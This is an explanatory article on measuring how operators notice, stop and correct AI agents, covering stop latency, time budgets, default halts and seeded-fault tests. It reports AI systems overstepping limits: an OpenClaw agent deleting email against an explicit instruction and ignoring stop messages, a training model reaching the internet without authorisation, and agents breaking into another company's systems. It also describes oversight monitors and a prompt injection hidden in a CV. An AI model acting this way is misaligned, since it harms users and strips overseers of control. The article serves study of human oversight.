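# Human takeover and correction of AI agents: how to measure attention, interruption and understanding of the agent's authority

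## What is measured when a person takes over from an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, sending messages, editing files or moving money. People and companies that use agents generally rely on a person, the operator, to notice when an agent goes wrong, stop it and fix the problem. A takeover happens when the operator stops the agent or assumes control of its task. Studies of takeover measure how quickly and reliably operators do this, how much effort they spend staying ready, and whether they know what the agent can do without asking them. Much of the method comes from aviation, driving and process control, where people have supervised automatic systems for decades.

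### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was working on her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp (TechRadar, *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw*). Yue ran it on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini.

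Yue attributes the unapproved deletions to the agent losing her instruction. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the conversation and everything the agent reads. When the window fills, the software replaces older material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the loss of detail to that in a JPEG image. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent afterwards said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, since her question had just restated the rule.

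The stop messages failed because OpenClaw did not recognise them as stop commands. In Willison's description of the screenshots, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent went on issuing commands. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software had until then recognised only "/stop" and six bare words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and only when the word was the entire message. PC Gamer noted that Yue never sent "stop" on its own. OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases in a release within days, and all three of Yue's now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, though "wait" does not. By default, any other message that arrives during a run only steers the agent at its next step.

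Yue gained control at the host computer, where she killed all the running processes. From her phone, she could send messages to the program but could not control it directly. If she had been on a train, noticing the problem would have done little good.

The story is based on Yue's own post and screenshots, and accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while the agent itself wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. The code shows that those three messages would not have triggered an abort in that version of OpenClaw, whoever sent them, and this is the point that matters most for measurement.

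### The terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It defines one as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, which is close to the definition above. The operator is whoever is responsible for watching, approving, stopping or correcting the agent. Yue was the operator of her own agent, but in a company the operator may be an employee who had no part in setting the agent up.

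Killing the processes was a takeover. Correction is a broader term for changing what the agent does or repairing what it did, whether or not the person takes over the task. It would include sending a message that redirects the agent, as well as restoring emails from the trash. An operator who is good at stopping an agent may still be poor at repairing what it did.

A mode is a setting that fixes what the agent does alone, what it asks about and what it cannot do. The agent's authority is the set of actions it can actually carry out without further approval. Yue's instruction changed neither, since the agent could delete mail both before and after she typed it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, has a category for rules like hers, which have no enforcement mechanism and rely only on "best-effort compliance from the agent".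 OpenClaw does offer approvals that software enforces, which are kept in a file on the host computer, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. After the incident the agent wrote Yue's rule into its memory file, where it would survive compaction, but the rule was still text for the model to read and no software enforced it.

Attention latency is the time from when a problem could first be noticed, or a notification is sent, until the operator attends to it. The published description doesn't give enough information to calculate it for Yue, because it includes times for her messages but not for the first deletion. The roughly three minutes between her question and "STOP OPENCLAW" are not part of this latency, because she was already attending to the problem when she asked the question.

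Interruption burden is the total effect on the operator of being interrupted by the agent's notifications and requests, measured in time, lost concentration, workload and fatigue. Anthropic uses "interruption" for the reverse, when a person interrupts the agent.

An authority surprise occurs when the agent's actual authority differs from what the operator believed it to be. This is a working term, not a standard measure. It follows "automation surprise" in aviation research, a term that *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) applies to cases where the autopilot surprises the flight crew by acting or failing to act. Yue's case is a plain example. In a subtler one, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for a tool to "Needs approval" and found that the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, in one instance creating an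 email draft. The only way to prevent this in the settings was to block the tool. An authority surprise can also occur when an operator expects the agent to continue but it waits for permission.

### Four ways to keep a person in charge

Most products use one or more of the following arrangements.

- Approval of every action: the agent stops before each consequential step and waits for an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*. The person has to read and judge each request, including the hundredth harmless one.
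- Review by another model: a second model checks proposed actions in the person's place. Cursor, a coding tool, reports that its reviewing model blocks around 4% of the actions it sees and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. The person has to know what the reviewer checks and what it skips, and has to deal with a request that may arrive without warning.
- Standing rules set in advance: somebody lists what the agent may do, what it must ask about and what it must never do, and software applies the list. An organisation can share one set of rules among all its developers, as Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions* describes. The work here is foresight, since the person has to think of the dangerous cases before they arise and remember later what the rules allow.
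- Watching with the option to interrupt: the agent carries on and the person steps in when something looks wrong. This asks for sustained attention, enough knowledge to recognise trouble in the agent's output, and a stop control that works.

Yue thought the agent would wait for her approval. In practice, it would proceed unless she interrupted it, and she did not know which words would do that.

Products mix these arrangements, which makes an agent's authority harder to know. Claude Code has six modes that the user can switch between during a session, and a rule that forbids an action applies even in the mode that otherwise allows everything. In February 2026 Anthropic described manual approval of each action as the default. Claude Code's documentation now gives "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions, as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and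 in the VS Code editor. Someone who learned the tool in February could easily be wrong today about whether a person or a model is checking the commands.

Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents and found that they tended towards two extremes, either prompting the user constantly or relying on a reviewing model that the user could barely see or control. Many users also move over time from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions.

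### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The machine does the task, while the person sets the goals, monitors progress and steps in when necessary. Woods and Sarter say the pilot of an automated aircraft becomes more of a manager and anomaly handler. They add that this role requires new knowledge, although airlines tend to expect automation to cut training costs.

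*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the role is so hard. It deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge calls these tasks an arbitrary collection. The operator's two general remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

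Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, but one who has spent months only monitoring may overshoot and make it oscillate. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the correction. Takeovers usually happen because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment.

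Knowledge suffers in the same way, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time for this and decides on minimal information.

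Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a computer does the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

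How much of this applies to AI agents is partly a matter of judgement. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and its passages about fine manual control have little relevance to someone supervising an email assistant. An agent's log is also busy, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly, although real faults may be just as rare. The points about knowledge apply better. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, meaning one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent, lasted about 45 seconds, which hardly gives the user time to lose track of the work. But by early January 2026 about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and a person who takes over after a turn that long has a lot to review.

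Later research on automation supports this. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews studies in which more automation improved results when all went well but worsened them when it failed, because people had come to depend on it. According to the review, the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take control. Part of the reason is that people use the time they gain to do something else. Yue said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

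### Why one number is not enough

Attention latency, interruption burden and authority surprise do not combine into a single human-control score for each deployment, partly because they are different sorts of thing. Attention latency is a time measured for a single event. Interruption burden builds up over a working day. An authority surprise begins with a mistaken belief, which an operator can hold for weeks before anything exposes it.

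Attention, interruption and understanding of the agent's authority can also vary independently. Yue was evidently paying attention, since she sent four messages in about three minutes, and the agent never interrupted her to ask for approval. But she misunderstood its authority, and a score that averaged the three measures would still have rated her setup fairly well.

Improving one measure can worsen another. Requiring approval for every action makes an unapproved deletion less likely, but it adds requests, and Michael and Roesner cite research in which people overwhelmed by prompts grant more than they should. Model review reduces the number of requests, but Cursor's 7% figure doesn't measure how fast people respond in those chats or whether they know what the agent did in the other 93%.

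The National Academies cite an experiment by Kaber and Endsley that separated the effects of two design choices. The level of automation mainly affected how aware people were of the situation, while how long they spent under automatic rather than manual control mainly affected their workload. A designer with only a combined score for awareness and workload would not know which choice to change.

Counting interruptions can mislead because people interrupt an agent for different reasons. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, and interpreted the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough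 help to continue alone. A higher rate could therefore reflect more alert users, a worse agent or less patience. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to know whether there was a problem to find and when it first became visible.

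## Working out how much time the operator has

Takeover time starts when a problem first becomes visible. How quickly the operator must act depends on how soon the agent can do irreversible harm. Taking two minutes to stop an agent is fine if it is drafting a report, but may be far too slow if it is transferring money.

### The timeline of a takeover

An evaluator can divide an incident into nine events:

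1. The problem begins, for example when the agent misreads a request.
2. The first sign appears somewhere the operator could see it, such as an unexpected line in the agent's log.
3. A notification arrives, if the system sends one.
4. The operator attends to the sign or the notification.
5. The operator understands what is wrong.
6. The operator decides what to do.
7. The operator commands a stop, which may first mean getting to a control that works.
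8. The agent's actions cease.
9. Somebody restores the files, accounts or records that the agent changed.

Attention latency ends at the fourth event. Stop latency is the time between the stop command and the end of the agent's actions. The time budget runs from the first sign to the point of no return, when harm becomes impossible to undo. A takeover is workable if:

time from first sign to halt + margin ≤ time budget

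The sum excludes the period before the first sign, because nobody could have reacted during it. The agent can still do harm in that period, and if the point of no return comes before the first sign, even an instant reaction is too late. The sum normally excludes restoration too, since it happens after the halt, but includes it when harm continues after the agent has stopped. For example, if an agent has published a password, somebody has to change it before the time budget runs out.

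An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why each event needs its own timestamp. A model in training made unauthorised contact with a chatbot on the internet. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's technical report, puts the contact at 09:50, the top-priority alert at 10:02 and a human reviewer's acknowledgement at 10:05. Staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı*. The alert came 12 minutes after the contact, the reviewer acknowledged it 3 minutes later, and the run stopped 149 minutes after that. An instant alert would have removed only 12 of the 164 minutes. The four timestamps do not separate the time spent understanding and deciding from the time spent carrying out the stop, so they cannot show whether the staff needed better information or a better stop control.

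### Finding the point of no return

The point of no return depends on the action, so one agent can have many. An evaluator can start by listing everything the agent's tools let it do, then work out who could undo each action, how, and until when. Trying the undo on a test account helps, since a restore function that nobody has used may not work.

Reversible actions, such as moving an email to the trash, leave the operator the most time. The operator can restore the email until the software empties the trash, which may be days later. The time can run out sooner if the missing email affects someone, for example if it was an invitation and they miss the meeting.

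When an action is partly reversible, people can recover less as time passes. A bank may be able to recall a payment until the recipient withdraws the money, and a company can take down a confidential document, but anyone who has read it will still know what it said. The evaluator has to decide which loss ends the operator's time budget. Nuclear analysts make a similar choice in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, where the time window ends either when the water boils or when the reactor core is damaged. Using the earlier event makes the test stricter.

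For an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting a file that has no backup, the point of no return is the moment the agent acts. The operator has time to prevent the action only if a sign of it appears beforehand, perhaps because the agent displays its plan. Without one, reacting faster doesn't help, and protection has to come from an approval step, a delay or a tool that lacks permission to take the action.

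Agents often carry out many small irreversible actions in a row, each with its own point of no return. The evaluator can then choose a tolerable loss and divide it by the rate at which the agent causes losses to get the operator's time budget. If losing 30 records is tolerable and the agent deletes 3 a second, the time budget is 10 seconds.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent starts permanently deleting the wrong items from a database at 3 a second, and the first deletion is also the first sign of trouble. The operator takes 40 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide to act. Reaching a working control takes another 60 seconds, and the agent takes 5 seconds to stop. In those 105 seconds, the agent deletes 315 items.

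| Change to the setup | Seconds of deletion | Items lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 315 |
| Agent stops in 1 second instead of 5 | 101 | 303 |
| Operator notices in 20 seconds instead of 40 | 85 | 255 |
| Operator reaches the control in 10 seconds instead of 60 | 55 | 165 |
| Agent pauses for 60 seconds before deleting | 45 | 135 |
| Agent pauses for 60 seconds and the control is 10 seconds away | 0 | 0 |
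| Agent pauses for 120 seconds before deleting | 0 | 0 |

The pause helps most. A 60-second pause saves 180 items, and any pause longer than 105 seconds saves all of them. Putting the stop control within 10 seconds' reach saves 150 items, while making the agent respond to the stop command 4 seconds sooner saves only 12. Summer Yue, who had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw, needed a stop control within easier reach.

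These results assume that the agent shows what it is about to delete when the pause begins, and that the operator notices this as quickly as they would notice the deletions. If the agent pauses without showing anything, the operator still gets no sign until the first deletion, so the pause delays the loss of 315 items but doesn't reduce it.

The example also treats 40 seconds as a constant, although some operators will be much slower than others. Fire Engineering describes a formula that nuclear analysts use to estimate the probability that a crew does not respond in time:

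P = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

T½ is the crew's median response time. T is the time window minus the manipulation time, which is how long the necessary actions take once the crew has identified them. σ describes how widely response times vary, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

In the table's example with a 120-second pause, reaching the control and stopping the agent take 65 seconds, which leaves 55 seconds for a response whose median is 40. If σ is 0.5 (also an invented value), the operator is too late about 26% of the time, even though the median times leave 15 seconds to spare. Reducing the failure rate to 5% would require a pause of about 156 seconds, which is 51 seconds more than the median total of 105. The formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of response times, and analysts developed it for plant crews.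 Applying it to people who supervise AI agents would require measuring σ for those people.

### Time limits for cars and nuclear plants

Regulators have written time limits into driving rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for extended periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

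When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on. This minimum risk manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except in a severe failure, when it may start at once.

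The driver's time budget is longer than the 10 seconds, because the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers about 361 metres in that time. Braking at 4 m/s², the limit that the regulation sets for most such manoeuvres, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the driver doesn't respond, the car therefore travels at least 524 metres after the demand before it stops. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the designer has to time the demand so that the car can stop before the event even if the driver does nothing.

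If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves by itself, since there is no time to involve the driver. The system also has to check beforehand that the driver is available, by looking for at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops as soon as a demand begins.

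Nuclear regulation relies on a time calculation for each action. During a fire, staff may have to operate equipment by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed acceptance criteria for these actions in a Federal Register notice (2005). The resulting NRC guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), compares the time available before the consequence the action is meant to prevent with the time needed to recognise the situation, get to the equipment and operate it. An action is feasible if a crew can finish it in the time available, and reliable if crews can be counted on to do so under varying conditions.

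One plant's evaluation under this guide, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, includes an estimate of how long the smoke detectors take to respond, photographs of the equipment and plans of the fire areas. An evaluation of an AI agent could easily leave out comparable details, such as how long an alert takes to reach a phone or whether the stop button works from the phone. In a Korean case study, Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) got their time information by interviewing plant operators. Interviews are cheaper than drills, but people may misjudge how fast they are.

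A single limit is easier to test and enforce, and it suits cars because they all perform much the same task. The nuclear approach usually fits AI agents better. The operator of an email agent might have days to recover a message the agent archived but no time to recall one it sent.

### OpenAI's 30 minutes and 35 seconds

OpenAI introduced a time limit for responding to alerts about its own research in August 2026, after its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If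 they cannot, they are "expected to pause the activity".

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the process as "immediately halted" at that point, but OpenAI's rule leaves the halt to people. If both periods run their full length, the activity can continue for an hour after the system surfaces it. In the September incident, counting 30 minutes from the 10:02 alert gives a deadline of 10:32, and the run went on for two hours beyond that.

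On 9 November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out the stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI repeated the figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an ID, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that ID still has permission before it produces more output. A stop order cancels the permission, but the software may not register the cancellation straight away because it caches permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says the delay is at most 35 seconds and that it is working to reduce it to zero.

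This figure is a stop latency. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that it excludes the time needed to detect the problem and decide to stop. If the staff had used their full 30 minutes in September and the stop had then taken 35 seconds, the run would have ended just after 10:32, about 43 minutes after the contact with the chatbot. An instant stop would have shortened that total by only 35 seconds.

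Stopping a model's output also may not stop the agent's actions. CIOL notes that the underlying research process may continue after it loses access to the model. Similarly, a script an agent has already started could keep deleting files after the agent itself has stopped. An evaluator should therefore measure stop latency at the system the agent acts on, for example from the stop command to the last deletion in the database's log. The evaluator should repeat the test at different points in the agent's work, since the delay may depend on what the agent is doing when the command arrives.

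### When nobody answers

Without a default halt, an agent carries on when its operator doesn't respond. In the invented example, an operator who is away for an hour loses 10,800 items. If the agent instead sends a notification at the first deletion, and software halts the agent when there is no answer within 60 seconds, the loss is 195 items however long the operator is away. That figure includes the same 5 seconds to stop. The waiting period still has to fit the time budget, because with a 30-minute wait the agent would delete 5,400 items before the halt began.

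The halt is more dependable if it does not need a person to trigger it. The car in Regulation 157 stops by itself, whereas OpenAI's August rule relied on staff. OpenAI's November safeguards include an automatic stop when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Raj reports that Control Room also denies all requests for model output if it breaks down, so models do not keep running without a stop system.

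A default halt is useful only if stopping is safe. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and Regulation 157 permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. An agent that halts while moving customer records could leave some in both databases and others in neither. Letting it finish the current record would avoid this but would increase the stop latency. In a nuclear plant fire, doing nothing may lead to harm, so the plant has to show in advance that its staff can act in time.

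An unnecessary halt loses work, takes time to investigate and delays anyone waiting for the result. After its September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports, and the company said that this hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. That pause followed a real breach, but a false alarm that led to a similar pause would be just as damaging. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many false alerts led to a halt.

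A rough calculation can show whether a default halt is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that an unanswered alert is real, H the harm that a halt would prevent and C the cost of halting unnecessarily. A default halt is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. If an unnecessary halt costs £200 and a real problem would cost £10,000, halting is worthwhile once about 2% of unanswered alerts are real. If a real problem would cost only £300, the threshold rises to 40%. An agent that pays invoices and drafts letters might therefore need a default halt for the payments but not for the letters.

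## Testing whether people notice that something is wrong

A time budget helps only if the operator notices the problem. Someone who approves a dangerous command without reading it has no reaction time to measure, and a faster stop control would not help them. Incident records are a poor guide to how often this happens because they leave out faults that nobody noticed.

An evaluator can get a better estimate by adding seeded faults to the agent's work. These are harmless errors or dangerous-looking requests that test whether the operator notices. The share that the operator catches is the operator's hit rate. Monitoring software also has a hit rate, so every published figure needs a label showing whether a person or a program caught the faults.

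### How to plant a fault

1. Choose faults that matter. A good starting point is the list of actions the agent can take, with the point of no return for each. Records of real failures help to make the faults realistic. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of the runs something in the record contradicted it before the failure. A realistic fault could therefore be a wrong assumption early in the log, with the contrary evidence a few screens further down.
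2. Make them harmless. The safest way is to change what the operator sees without changing what the agent does, so that a wrong approval has no effect. If the operator needs to be able to act on the fault, the evaluator can use a copy of the system with invented data. A catch can cause trouble too. In a mammography experiment that WBUR (2011) describes, radiologists who found cancer on a planted scan learned at once that it was planted, so that they would not waste time trying to reach the patient's doctor.
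3. Hide the timing. The faults should appear at random points, including late in long sessions, and operators should not know which behaviour the evaluator is measuring. They can know that tests take place. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it.
4. Keep them rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only one raised detection, which was to add bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. An evaluator who plants too many faults measures an alertness that the test itself has created.
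5. Record false rejections as well as catches. An operator who refuses every request has a perfect hit rate and is no use to anyone. The evaluator should count the harmless requests that the operator refused and log the time of every response. Notification precision, the share of the system's own notifications that concern a real problem, is a separate measure.
6. Debrief. It is best to start with a neutral question, because "Did you see the fake deletion?" gives the answer away. Operators should then learn which faults were planted. Otherwise someone who realises they approved a deletion may spend the afternoon looking for the files.

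Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, show how much the measured rate of noticing depends on the wording of the debrief. They gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that had been deliberately compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Afterwards they asked, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?" and counted anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having noticed. In the basic condition, with only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed by this measure. Across the whole study, only 2.7% of participants could also describe what had happened.

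Both figures have weaknesses. A debrief relies on memory, and every task contained an attack, so nobody knows how many people would have answered "unsure" after a task without one. Li and colleagues also tested stronger warnings and report that more people noticed, up to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. But they give two conflicting sets of group sizes for the three conditions, so that comparison is hard to rely on.

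### Long watches and rare faults

Hiding when faults will occur and keeping them rare both make a test slower and more expensive. Two lines of older research support doing so, one on keeping watch for long periods and one on detecting rare targets.

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes his Clock Test, in which participants watched a pointer that moved the same distance every second and reported each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. After the first half hour they missed many more skips, and they did not recover while the session continued. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the kind of result behind Bainbridge's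 half-hour limit on watching. A break after 30 minutes restored performance completely. Shalev adds that telling people to expect more signals at a certain point had no effect. A ten-minute test with an alert volunteer will therefore tend to overestimate how much the same person would catch in the second hour of a shift.

Tired observers may detect fewer targets because they see less, or because they see just as much but report less of it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research that mostly uses signal detection theory to separate these explanations. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they report one. The hit rate falls whether sensitivity drops or the criterion rises, and only the false alarm rate helps to tell the two apart. Researchers still disagree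 about how far sensitivity declines, partly because people on a long watch may simply stop looking, which is hard to distinguish from a change in both sensitivity and the criterion.

People often miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30% and decided more quickly that there was nothing to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

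Both effects apply to agents, but to different parts of the operator's work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in vigilance experiments is brief, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Watching a log scroll past resembles watching Mackworth's clock, while answering permission prompts is closer to reading mammograms, because each prompt waits for an answer. But more time to look does not guarantee attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that some misses are slips, in which a person used to answering "nothing here" does so too fast. An evaluator should therefore log any approval that the operator tries to take back a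 moment later.

The mammography experiment shows that a test can overstate how well people notice faults if it makes faults common. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%. Jeremy Wolfe told WBUR that the important result was the gap between the two rates, and that the 30% did not measure the hospital's usual performance.

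People who know what the evaluator is looking for are much like the radiologists in the later session. They expect a target, look specifically for it, and accept more false alarms to find it. At work, they have a job to finish, and nearly everything they check is fine. An announced test can show whether someone is able to recognise a dangerous command, but not whether they will do so during ordinary work.

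### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large seeded-fault trial that compared people with the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

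The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval, about 11.6% to 15.8%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89% (about 87% to 91%). These intervals cover only chance variation between cases. If the trial reused a small set of commands, the auto mode interval is too narrow, because the model would tend to make the same decision each time a command was repeated.

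Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the second column shows, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. If the testers and the model had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding a tester as a backup to auto mode would have raised the total number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

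The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt after many harmless repetitions. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 or more prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

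The trial also shows why false rejections matter. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z is the inverse of the function Φ in the nuclear formula. A d′ of 0 means that a person cannot tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but says that Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early on to about 0.2 after 50 prompts, which is close to guessing. If their refusals of harmless commands fell to 0.5% over the same period, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and they had only become more reluctant to refuse anything. Clearer prompts might help in the first case, and a less disruptive way to refuse might help in the second.

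The main limit on the trial is that Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in codebases that weren't their own, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. This may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, and we can't tell from the trial which effect was larger. Only a very large bias could explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to engineers working on their own production database.

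Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The trial is weak evidence of how well they would do this, because reviewing one important change is a different task from responding to the fifty-first routine prompt.

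### Obvious and silent faults

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial were plain to anyone who read them, but many of an agent's mistakes are harder to see. A program may run, pass its tests and still give the wrong answer in some cases. Evaluators have to decide whether to plant obvious or silent faults, because the two test different abilities. An obvious fault, such as a failed test or an error message, shows whether the operator responds to a warning, while a silent fault shows whether the operator checks for problems without one. Developers are particularly exposed to silent faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat test results as guarantees that code is correct.

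In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should have been zero.

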